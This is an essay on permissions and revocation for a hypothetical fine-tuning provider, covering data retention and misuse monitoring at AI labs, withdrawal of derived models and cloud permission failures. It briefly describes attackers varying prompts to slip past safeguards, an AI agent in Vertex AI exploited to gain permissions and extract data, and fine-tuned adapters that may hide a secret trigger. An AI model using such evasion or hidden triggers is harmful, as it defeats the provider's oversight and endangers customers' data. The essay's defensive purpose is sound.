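Some hospitals, banks and law firms want zero data retention, under which the provider discards each prompt and answer once it has processed the request. This makes some misuse hard to detect. Anthropic gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will get past the safeguards. Such an attack is hard to recognize without comparing the requests.

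In response, Anthropic began on 9 June 2026 to keep prompts and answers from its most capable models for 30 days by default, even for customers with zero-retention agreements for other models. Its Cyber Verification Program also requires retention, although organizations with an exemption can take part without it for internal work.

Many regulated companies found this difficult, so Anthropic worked with more than 100 customers to design an alternative. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a scheme in which the text can stay in the customer's own cloud account, under the customer's encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of the text for misuse and stolen logins, and the customer's own staff review whatever it flags. Anthropic planned to introduce this in phases from autumn 2026. Until then, eligible customers can use its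 Fable models with zero retention for internal work, though Anthropic reserves the right in *Covered Models* to withdraw this arrangement, for instance after misuse.

OpenAI started from the opposite position in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), which promised to keep offering zero retention and previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. The system looks for patterns across a customer's requests while the text stays in storage the customer controls. The customer gets the full alert, and OpenAI learns only its category and severity. The main exception is images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which OpenAI keeps for review and reporting. OpenAI also warns that some features may still store data when zero retention is on.

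Approval for OpenAI's Daybreak doesn't include zero retention. A customer that has both must set up Private Safety Processing before it can use GPT-6 Cyber.

OpenAI and Anthropic both plan to let the customer hold the text while the provider's software monitors it. Their plans have become similar since Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), whose headline contrasts the two companies.

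Each model on AWS's Bedrock service has a list of acceptable data retention settings, and AWS automatically blocks requests to the model from accounts with any other setting. To use Claude Fable 5, customers originally had to let AWS share their data with Anthropic. According to AWS's *Data retention*, they now only need to let AWS review it.

Leaving the text with the customer works well when an outsider has stolen the customer's login, but badly when the customer is the attacker and therefore holds the evidence. OpenAI's category and severity signal helps, because OpenAI can act on it without seeing the text. Marlow could go further by hashing each prompt and answer as it processes them, keeping the hash and discarding the text. In a later investigation, the hospital could supply the text and Marlow could check that nobody had altered it. Marlow should mix a random value into each hash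 and leave that value with the hospital. Otherwise, someone could identify a short prompt by hashing likely guesses. Marlow still couldn't force a customer to produce the text, but it could treat a refusal as a reason to suspend access.

Unlike prompting, fine-tuning produces an adapter that can memorize its training data, as Ronaghi and colleagues showed. A provider that deletes the hospital's notes but still hosts the adapter may therefore still hold some of their contents. A hospital that wants nothing kept has to have the adapter deleted too.

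### Withdrawing each kind of access

Revocation, or withdrawing a right already granted, works differently for each object. The times below are reasonable targets for Marlow, not measurements.

| Object | How to withdraw it | How fast | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login or key | Reject it on every server | Seconds | A server relies on an earlier approval |
| Role | Remove the person from it | By the next request | The person has the same right by another route |
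| Running job | Stop it at the next check of the grant | Minutes | The service checks only at the start |
| Hosted checkpoint | Block it, then delete it | Seconds to block, days to delete every backup | Someone restores a backup |
| Derived model | Find it in the job records and block it | Minutes with complete records, weeks without | A link is missing |
| Exported weights | Demand deletion | Never with certainty | Nobody can check for hidden copies |

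Microsoft invalidated the stolen signing key on 24 June 2023, eight days after the State Department reported the intrusion. It also had to clear data stored in other systems so they would stop accepting credentials derived from the key. The hackers almost immediately tried phishing instead, which Microsoft took as a sign that it had shut them out.

Microsoft's own systems no longer signed anything with the cancelled key, so investigators could attribute every later use of it to the hackers. Marlow should likewise keep logging attempts to use a cancelled key.

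If nobody notices a theft, an expiry time such as Anthropic's seven-day limit on some API keys still ends the thief's access.

In Tinker, removing Lena's own Member role doesn't change her access if her team has the same role on the project. An administrator should therefore check what she can still use after the change. If nothing else gives her access, she loses even the models she trained, which stay with the project.

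**Running jobs.** A service that checks the grant only when a job starts may go on training for hours after an administrator cancels the grant. Marlow could check it every five minutes while the job runs. A customer's own training loop is easier to stop, because each step is a new request that Marlow can refuse. Marlow should save the model's state before stopping either kind of job, so that investigators can examine it and an honest customer can resume training.

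**Hosted checkpoints.** Marlow should block a harmful checkpoint immediately but delete it only after an investigation, because the checkpoint is evidence. It also has to control the backups. In Tinker, only a Manager can delete a checkpoint, but any Member can restore it if the organization has paid for backups. This is a sensible protection against accidents, but only the provider should be able to restore a checkpoint it has withdrawn for safety reasons.

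A provider can withdraw every other kind of access by refusing the customer's requests to its servers, but someone with a copy of the exported weights can run the model without sending any requests. An exported adapter is a partial exception if the provider still hosts the only copy of the base model.

### Models derived from a withdrawn model

By the time Marlow withdraws S3, the hospital may have made other models from it:

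- S4 is an exact copy in another project.
- S5 is S3 after more training on newer notes.
- S6 is a separate adapter trained on summaries that S3 wrote.

Marlow can find S4 and S5 by following the parent links in its records. Without those links, as with copies in Tinker, it could still find S4 by comparing hashes of the weights, since an exact copy has the same hash. This wouldn't find S5, which has a different hash because training changed its weights. S6 never had S3's weights, so Marlow will find it only if the job record also lists which models generated the training examples. If the hospital trained S6 with another company, Marlow has no record of it.

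Marlow should suspend every descendant of S3 it finds, then decide what to do with each based on why it withdrew S3. If the hospital had no right to use some of the notes, S4 and S5 must be withdrawn too, because both may have memorized them. S6 may also have to be withdrawn if S3's summaries repeated the notes. If the problem was the methotrexate error, the newer notes may have corrected it in S5, and a test can show whether they did. If an intruder trained S3, a test is weaker evidence, because S5 may have inherited a secret trigger that the test misses. Retraining S5 from the original model would be safer.

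### Lapse, notice and appeals

A thief can exploit training rights that a customer no longer uses. OpenAI's 60-day inactivity rule was a step in closing its fine-tuning service, but a provider that plans to keep offering fine-tuning can use a similar rule for security. Marlow could end a customer's training rights after 60 days without a training job and leave the customer's finished models running. A hospital that retrains only once a year would lose those rights between jobs, so the person responsible should be able to restore them with a single confirmation while the grant is still in effect. The rights should lapse automatically. Microsoft's 2016 key, for example, remained valid because retiring it depended on people carrying out a plan.

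A provider can also reduce access without ending it. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw a customer's cybersecurity access. Marlow could move the hospital back to preset values while investigating a suspicious job.

Customers need to know what has happened, and an email may not be enough. Microsoft told victims of Storm-0558 by text message, email and pop-up, but some of them took the notices for spam. Congressman Don Bacon thought an email asking him to change his password looked fraudulent, so he changed it without using the link. A month later, the FBI told him that hackers had got into his account. The FBI eventually arranged contact with every account owner it had identified. Marlow should put the notice in the hospital's console and telephone the person responsible. The notice should list what Marlow has suspended and what still works, give the general reason, and explain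 how to appeal.

How much warning a provider should give before withdrawing access depends on the reason. A provider retiring a model can give months of warning, as OpenAI has done for GPT-5.5 Cyber, which leaves its API on 1 February 2027. But if a provider suspects misuse, it should suspend access before notifying the user, because a warning would give an attacker time to collect more of the model's answers.

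OpenAI includes an appeal link in its deactivation notices and offers a separate form to people who can't open the email. But an appeal achieves little if nobody handling it can change the result. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user described losing access after more than a month because of the verification fault mentioned earlier. The user verified again as asked, and the system found them ineligible. Support staff reportedly couldn't restore the old result or change the new one. This is one customer's account, and the first approval may have been the mistake. A good audit trail would let a reviewer compare the evidence behind both decisions.

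Zero retention can also make an appeal harder to win. OpenAI lets customers share prompts and answers to show that flagged activity was legitimate, but a customer that kept no copy cannot do this. The hospital should therefore store its own prompts and answers until the deadline for an appeal passes.

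## How permission schemes have failed in operating systems and clouds

Operating systems and cloud services have used permissions for decades, and courts, regulators and security researchers have documented some of the failures. Five causes recur: rights bundled too coarsely, permission requests that users don't read, grants that aren't reduced when they're no longer needed, services with more rights than their callers, and tokens that give access to too much. A provider can test its own tiers for each of these problems before a customer or an attacker finds them.

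### Rights bundled too coarsely

Traditional Unix systems checked the permissions of ordinary programs but skipped those checks for programs running as root, the administrator's account. A program that needed root only to set the clock could therefore also read every file and stop every other program. An attacker who exploited a bug in that program gained the same powers.

Linux developers tried to fix this by splitting root's power into "capabilities" that an administrator can grant separately. Each one covers a kind of operation, such as setting the clock, and unlike a capability token, it doesn't name an object. Kerrisk (2012), in *CAP_SYS_ADMIN*, counted 36 of these privileges in Linux 3.2 and found that one of them, CAP_SYS_ADMIN, again carried much of root's power.

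| Code examined | Checks for CAP_SYS_ADMIN | All privilege checks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux 2.2, without most hardware-specific code | 23 | 147 | 16% |
| Linux 3.2, without most hardware-specific code | 167 | 552 | 30% |
| Linux 3.2, all code | 451 | 1,167 | 39% |

When Kerrisk repeated the count for all code in 2019, the share had risen to just over 45 percent, according to his update in LWN's *Comments on "CAP_SYS_ADMIN"*.

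Nobody planned for the Linux privilege CAP_SYS_ADMIN to cover so many operations. Developers who added a feature had to choose which privilege would guard it, with little guidance and no central authority to ask. System administrators would probably use the feature, so a privilege named for them seemed a safe choice. Kerrisk suggested, not quite seriously, renaming it CAP_AS_GOOD_AS_ROOT, because a program that holds it has several ways to gain all the other privileges.

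Splitting a large privilege is slow once programs depend on it. Older programs rely on CAP_SYS_ADMIN, so Kerrisk proposed that Linux accept either the old privilege or its replacement for each operation that developers moved. Existing programs would keep working, but with excess power until someone reduced it. Developers have separated some operations this way. The Linux manual's *capabilities(7)* lists a performance-monitoring privilege split off in Linux 5.8, but still calls CAP_SYS_ADMIN "overloaded".

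Readers who commented on Kerrisk's article disagreed about how much it helps to split root's powers into separate privileges. One argued that forty privileges are no better than one if each leads to root. Another wanted new powers added to CAP_SYS_ADMIN, which everyone already knew was dangerous, because adding them to a narrow privilege would silently give them to programs that already held it. A third thought even imperfect splits were useful for preventing accidents.

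The second reader's worry applies to Marlow. Tier 3 customers may "change listed settings", and whenever Marlow's engineers add a setting to the training service, the easiest choice is to add it to that list, which gives it to every tier 3 customer at once. If the new setting were α, the adapter's scaling factor, customers could partly get around the limit on the learning rate.

Marlow can look for this problem in two ways. At each release, it can count how many permission checks in its code each right satisfies, as Kerrisk suggested for Linux, and watch for a right whose share keeps growing. It can also give a tester one right at a time and see whether the tester can use it to gain another. If so, Marlow should rate the first right as if it included the second. Marlow has an advantage over Linux because its grants expire. It can split a right when customers renew, and within a year nobody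 will hold the old version.

### Requests nobody reads

When a user installed an app in 2011, Android listed the permissions the app requested, and the user could accept all of them or cancel. This could work only if developers asked for what their apps needed and users read the list.

In *Android Permissions Demystified*, Felt, Chin and colleagues (2011) studied whether developers request more permissions than their apps need. They built a tool that compares the permissions an app requests with the ones its code could use. Android's documentation gave permission requirements for only 78 of the functions that apps could call, so the team tested Android itself and found requirements for 1,259. About a third of the 940 apps they examined requested permissions they didn't need. Among the apps that the tool could analyse fully, 56 percent of those with excess permissions had just one, and 94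 percent had four or fewer. The team checked a sample by hand and found that about 7 percent of the tool's warnings were wrong.

Many of the unnecessary permission requests came from confusion. Developers mixed up permissions with similar names, copied bad advice from message boards, or forgot to remove a permission they had used only for testing. Of the apps that needlessly requested camera access, 81 percent opened the phone's own camera app to take the picture, which required no permission. Developers also had a reason to request permissions they might need later, because an Android app stopped updating automatically if its new version requested more. Felt and colleagues did not measure how many developers did this deliberately.

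Some of these mistakes were harmless. About 9 percent of the apps with excess permissions requested permissions that Android reserves for the phone's manufacturer, and Android ignored those requests. The fixed ceiling in each of Marlow's tiers protects against excess requests in the same way.

*Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) tested whether Android users noticed and understood permission warnings, using an online survey of 308 people and a laboratory study of 25. In both studies, only 17 percent paid attention to permissions during an installation. In the laboratory, 42 percent didn't know that permissions existed. When the survey asked what three permissions allowed an app to do, 3 percent of respondents got all three right. The warnings still helped some people, because a fifth of the laboratory participants could describe a time they had cancelled an installation over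 permissions. Android now asks for the riskier permissions while an app is running, so these figures describe its old design.

Marlow's reviewers are paid to read requests, so they should read them more carefully than someone installing a game reads its permissions. But a reviewer who has approved 200 ordinary requests may stop reading closely, and a hospital administrator who clicks through a list of roles is in much the same position as the phone users. Marlow can measure how closely reviewers read by planting test requests for obviously unneeded rights, such as a retailer's request for looser malware safeguards to write polite emails. If reviewers approve 6 of 20 planted requests, they are missing 30 percent of the easiest cases. Marlow could also ask administrators, a day after they assign a role, what its holder can do. If most get it wrong, Marlow should rewrite the role's description.

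Marlow could create the same incentive as the update rule. If the hospital has to wait two months for each additional right, it will ask on the first day for everything it can imagine needing. Temporary elevation removes that incentive only if Marlow decides on requests quickly.

### Grants nobody trims

Permissions that match a customer's work at approval can become too broad as the work changes. Customers report missing permissions but rarely unused ones, so the provider has to look for unused permissions itself.

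A provider with a good audit trail can find these rights by calculating

share used = permissions used during the period / permissions granted

Suppose the hospital's staff hold 20 permissions, counting each right over each object separately, and used 9 of them (45 percent) in six months, according to the log. Marlow should review the 11 unused permissions starting with the highest harm scores, because one unused right to loosen safeguards matters more than several to read test results. Some unused permissions may still be necessary, such as the right to restore a backup. The hospital can give these up and request them as temporary elevations when needed, provided someone can approve urgent requests at night.

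Customers may also start with too much access because they followed the provider's instructions. According to AWS, a customer requesting a subscription to Nova Forge must sign in with a role that is tagged for Nova Forge and has either the AdministratorAccess or the AmazonSageMakerFullAccess policy attached. AdministratorAccess covers the customer's whole AWS account. AmazonSageMakerFullAccess is narrower but still covers far more of SageMaker, Amazon's machine-learning service, than subscribing to one product should require.

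Since AWS asks for these policies by name, a hospital that wrote its own narrow policy would presumably not qualify. The setup instructions don't mention removing the broad policy afterwards, and busy administrators tend to leave a working role alone. AWS may require the standard policies because they prevent many support calls about missing permissions. This is a risk in the setup process, not a reported breach. A careful customer could create a role just for managing the subscription and let nobody use it for training.

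Marlow should follow its own setup guide in a fresh account and list everything the resulting role can do. Its engineers can then remove one permission at a time to find the minimum, as they would for a tier. If the guide grants more than that, they should change it, because most customers will copy it exactly.

### A service with more rights than its caller

Capital One, a US bank, stored credit card applications on servers and in folders rented from Amazon. In 2019, an intruder stole data on 98 million Americans from this storage. According to the FBI's account in *Complaint for Violation of 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(2)* (Martini, 2019), a misconfigured firewall let the intruder send commands to one of the bank's servers and get credentials for a role whose name linked it to the firewall. That role could list more than 700 storage folders and copy data from some of them.

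A web firewall filters traffic and seems to have no need to read credit card applications. The bank told the FBI that the role did not normally list storage folders. This permission was therefore both an excess right in a service and a grant that nobody had cut back.

The stolen data included about 120,000 Social Security numbers and 77,000 bank account numbers. The intruder, a former Amazon engineer, had scanned for the same weakness elsewhere. According to the Ninth Circuit's *USA v. Thompson* (2025), she obtained credentials from at least 200 organizations and data from at least 30. The Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2021) lists a state agency and a public research university among the other victims. She could copy data only where the stolen credentials allowed it, so narrower permissions may have protected some of the organizations that lost credentials but no data.

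Capital One learned of the theft from a stranger's email on 17 July 2019, 117 days after the intruder began copying files. The bank's logs had recorded her commands. In August 2020, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a US banking regulator, fined the bank $80 million for failing to assess the risks properly before it moved to the cloud and for correcting the problems too slowly. The OCC also found that the bank had not dealt with alerts effectively, a finding the bank neither admitted nor denied. A jury convicted the intruder in 2022, and a court ordered her to pay more than $40 million in restitution.

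Services are easier to watch than people because they repeat the same few actions. If a role that never lists folders lists 700, someone should investigate immediately. Marlow can record what each of its services does in a normal month, remove permission for everything else, and raise an alarm when a service attempts something new.

Google's Vertex AI had a similar problem inside the customization service itself. In 2024, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found two weaknesses. Google fixed both after the team reported them.

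The first flaw affected custom training jobs, which Google ran under an identity called a service agent. By default, this agent could read, write and delete every storage folder in the customer's project and read every table in its main database service. Unit 42's *ModeLeak* reports that someone with only the permission to create a custom job could therefore reach all of that data. The service agent was a confused deputy, like Tymshare's compiler, but the caller could supply the code to run and didn't have to trick an existing program.

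The second weakness affected finished models. Deploying a model also ran the software packaged with it. Unit 42 altered that software in a test model and found that it ran under an identity with read-only permissions. Those permissions were still enough to copy every other model deployed in the project, including the adapters of fine-tuned language models. Google's console had disabled the "export" button for those models, but the identity could read the adapter files directly from storage.

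Unit 42 worked in its own test project and did not report that anyone had used either weakness against a customer. The models and customer data it reached all belonged to that project, but this is not very reassuring for a hospital that keeps psychiatric notes and discharge summaries in the same project. Unit 42 recommends letting very few people deploy models in a sensitive project and keeping test models away from production. It also sells tools for managing these risks, but its advice can be followed without them.

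In April 2026, Security Point Break (2026) described research that found a similar problem in Vertex AI, where an AI agent running inside the platform could be used to gain extra permissions and extract data. Google clarified its documentation and now recommends that customers replace the default service agent with their own account, limited to the rights it needs. This works, but customers who never read the recommendation keep the default. A safer design would make the limited account the default and require customers to request any additional rights.

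Unit 42 has also described a problem with how Google's software uploaded models. If a customer didn't choose a storage folder, the software picked one with a predictable name and did not check who owned it. A stranger who had already created a folder with that name could receive the customer's model and replace it before the customer deployed it.

Marlow can test for all of this with a harmless training job. A tester who holds only the right to start jobs submits one that tries to open every object in the customer's project, then every object belonging to a second test customer. Marlow calculates

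excess reach = objects the job can open − objects named in its request

If a job names four objects but can open 60, its excess reach is 56, when it should be 0. The test should try to read the files directly from storage, because the permissions may still allow access even when a button in the console is disabled. Marlow should repeat the test with a finished adapter that is answering requests, since it runs under a different identity.

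### Tokens that reach too far

In July 2020, AI researchers at Microsoft published image-recognition models on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Their download link used an SAS token, a signed web address that lets anyone who has it use files in Microsoft's Azure cloud. The token's creator chooses which files it covers, what people may do with them and when it expires. Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* compares the researchers' purpose with the access their link gave anyone who found it.

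| | What the task needed | What the token allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Files | The published models | The whole storage account, with 38 terabytes of private data |
| Actions | Read | Read, change and delete |
| Expiry | A date when someone would review the link | October 2051 |

The private data included backups of two employees' computers, which contained passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages from 359 employees. Anyone with the link could also have replaced the published models. The models were in a file format that can run code when loaded, so an attacker could have infected the computers of people who downloaded them.

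The first version of the token was due to expire in October 2021, but the researchers renewed it for 30 years. An expiry date does little to limit access if people can renew a grant without checking what it covers. Wiz, a cloud security company, found the link on 22 June 2023, and Microsoft cancelled the token two days later, almost three years after the researchers published it.

Wiz and Microsoft disagree about the cause. Microsoft (2023) blames a mistake by one researcher and maintains that the token feature had no security flaw. Wiz puts more of the blame on the feature. A user could create this type of token on their own computer without leaving a record in Azure, so an administrator could not list the existing tokens. To cancel one, the administrator had to replace the account key used to sign it, which also cancelled every other token signed with that key. Microsoft points out that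 Azure offers finer control for customers who link their tokens to a stored policy.

Both accounts are consistent with the facts, but Wiz's is more useful to a designer. People will make mistakes with tokens, and those mistakes do more damage when a system lets one person create a token that gives access to everything for 30 years and leaves no record. Microsoft's safety check also failed, because its scanner had found the link but the finding was wrongly marked as a false alarm. Microsoft says that no customer data was exposed, and neither company reported that an outsider other than Wiz had used the token.

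Microsoft now recommends that SAS tokens last an hour or less. That limit suits a training job, but it would not have helped here, because a public download link has to keep working. Wiz's suggestion to use a separate storage account for anything shared with outsiders fits this case better, because even a carelessly configured token could then have exposed only files meant to be public.

Customers can also copy Marlow's macaroons without its knowledge, but the copies share one number, so Marlow can cancel them all without affecting other tokens. It should confirm this with a drill in which one employee leaks a test token on purpose and the others have to find and cancel it. Marlow should record how long they take and whether any other token stops working.

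A more dangerous token came to light in July 2025. Microsoft's Entra ID service stores organizations' user accounts and checks their logins, and each organization has a separate area called a tenant. Some of Microsoft's own services used "actor tokens" to act for users in the background. Dirk-jan Mollema, the security researcher who discovered the flaw, explains in *One Token to rule them all* that a service with one of these tokens could act as any user in a tenant for 24 hours. Nobody could revoke the token during that time, Microsoft did not log its creation, and the customer's own login restrictions did not apply to it.

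These tokens were meant to work only within one tenant, but an older interface to Entra ID did not check which tenant a token came from. With a token from his own test tenant, Mollema could act as any user in another tenant, including an administrator with full control. He tried this only in tenants he was allowed to use, but believes it would have worked on almost every organization in Entra ID, except probably those in separate national clouds. As in the Storm-0558 intrusion, a Microsoft service accepted a token outside its intended scope.

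Microsoft fixed the flaw three days after Mollema reported it and found no sign of abuse in its internal records. This is encouraging but not conclusive. An intruder who only read data through the old interface would have left no trace in the customer's logs, although most changes would have been logged.

Marlow can look for the same error with two test customers, A and B, by sending every kind of request with A's token and B's files, then with B's token and A's files. If the service has 40 operations, all 80 requests should fail. The test has to include old interfaces that few customers still use, because they may lack a check that developers added to the new version. It should also cover the tokens that Marlow's own services use, which need an expiry time, a log entry and a way to cancel them, just as customers' tokens do.

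### When to run the tests

Software can run several of these tests whenever Marlow changes its service. The others take people's time, so Marlow should schedule them.

| Test | When | What should lead to a change |
|---|---|---|
| Count the checks that each right satisfies | Every release | One right's share keeps growing |
| Give a tester a single right | Every release | The tester gains another right |
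| Plant requests for unneeded rights | Every month | Reviewers approve them |
| Compare permissions granted with permissions used | Every renewal | A permission has gone unused |
| Follow the setup guide in a fresh account | When the guide changes | The new role can do more than the setup needs |
| Run a job that tries to open everything | Every release | Its excess reach is above 0 |
| Leak and cancel a test token | Twice a year | Cancelling is slow, or stops other tokens |
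| Use one customer's token on another's files | Every release | Any request succeeds |

If Marlow can automate only two tests at first, it should choose the job that tries to open everything and the test across customers. A failure in either could expose other customers' data, while an unread request or an untrimmed grant usually puts only one customer at risk. A small provider could reasonably plant fake requests less often, since a team that reviews ten applications a month would soon recognize them.

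### Where the comparison with files breaks down

These tests show who can reach which objects. They should work about as well on Marlow's files and tokens as on Microsoft's or Amazon's, and Vertex AI is itself a customization service. They are much less informative about the models. Unlike a copied file, a copied model usually changes, because the customer goes on to train it and ends up with a model that nobody has tested.

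An operating system's permissions put a firm limit on what a program can do. A program that holds only the Linux privilege for setting the clock can set the wrong time, but can't use that privilege to read a file. The right to train a model doesn't limit the outcome in this way. Two customers could train with the same right, settings and number of examples, and one could produce a good summarizer while the other produced a model as hostile as those Betley and colleagues trained. Marlow can narrow the right, but the outcome will still depend on the data.

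It is also harder to say which rights a customer needs. Felt and colleagues could decide whether an app needed a permission because Android would refuse certain requests without it. The hospital's training job will run with or without the right to adjust the learning rate. The adjusted version might include 97 percent of the drugs in the notes, compared with 95 percent for the preset version. The log can show that the hospital used the right, but not whether it made a worthwhile difference. To find out, Marlow or the hospital would have to run a second training job with the other setting and compare the results.

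Tests of permissions are more conclusive than tests of behavior. If a service refuses a request because the token belongs to another customer, it will refuse the same request tomorrow unless someone changes the code or the permissions. A model may answer the same question differently each time. If a model gives a harmful answer to a fraction p of harmful prompts, the chance that it gives none in n randomly chosen prompts is

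(1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.037 and n = 80, this is about 0.05, so a model that passes 80 prompts could still fail about one in 27, and an attacker would not choose prompts at random. By contrast, the 80 requests across customers cover every operation in both directions, so they nearly settle the question for the code Marlow tested.

A model can also do harm through malicious code in its file or through the answers it gives. The files that Microsoft published and the model that Unit 42 deployed could both have carried such code. A scanner can look for it, and a safer file format can keep it out. But a model may give dangerous advice because of its weights, even if its file contains no malicious code. A hospital that receives a model from another organization has to scan the file before loading it, then test the model's answers before any physician relies on them.
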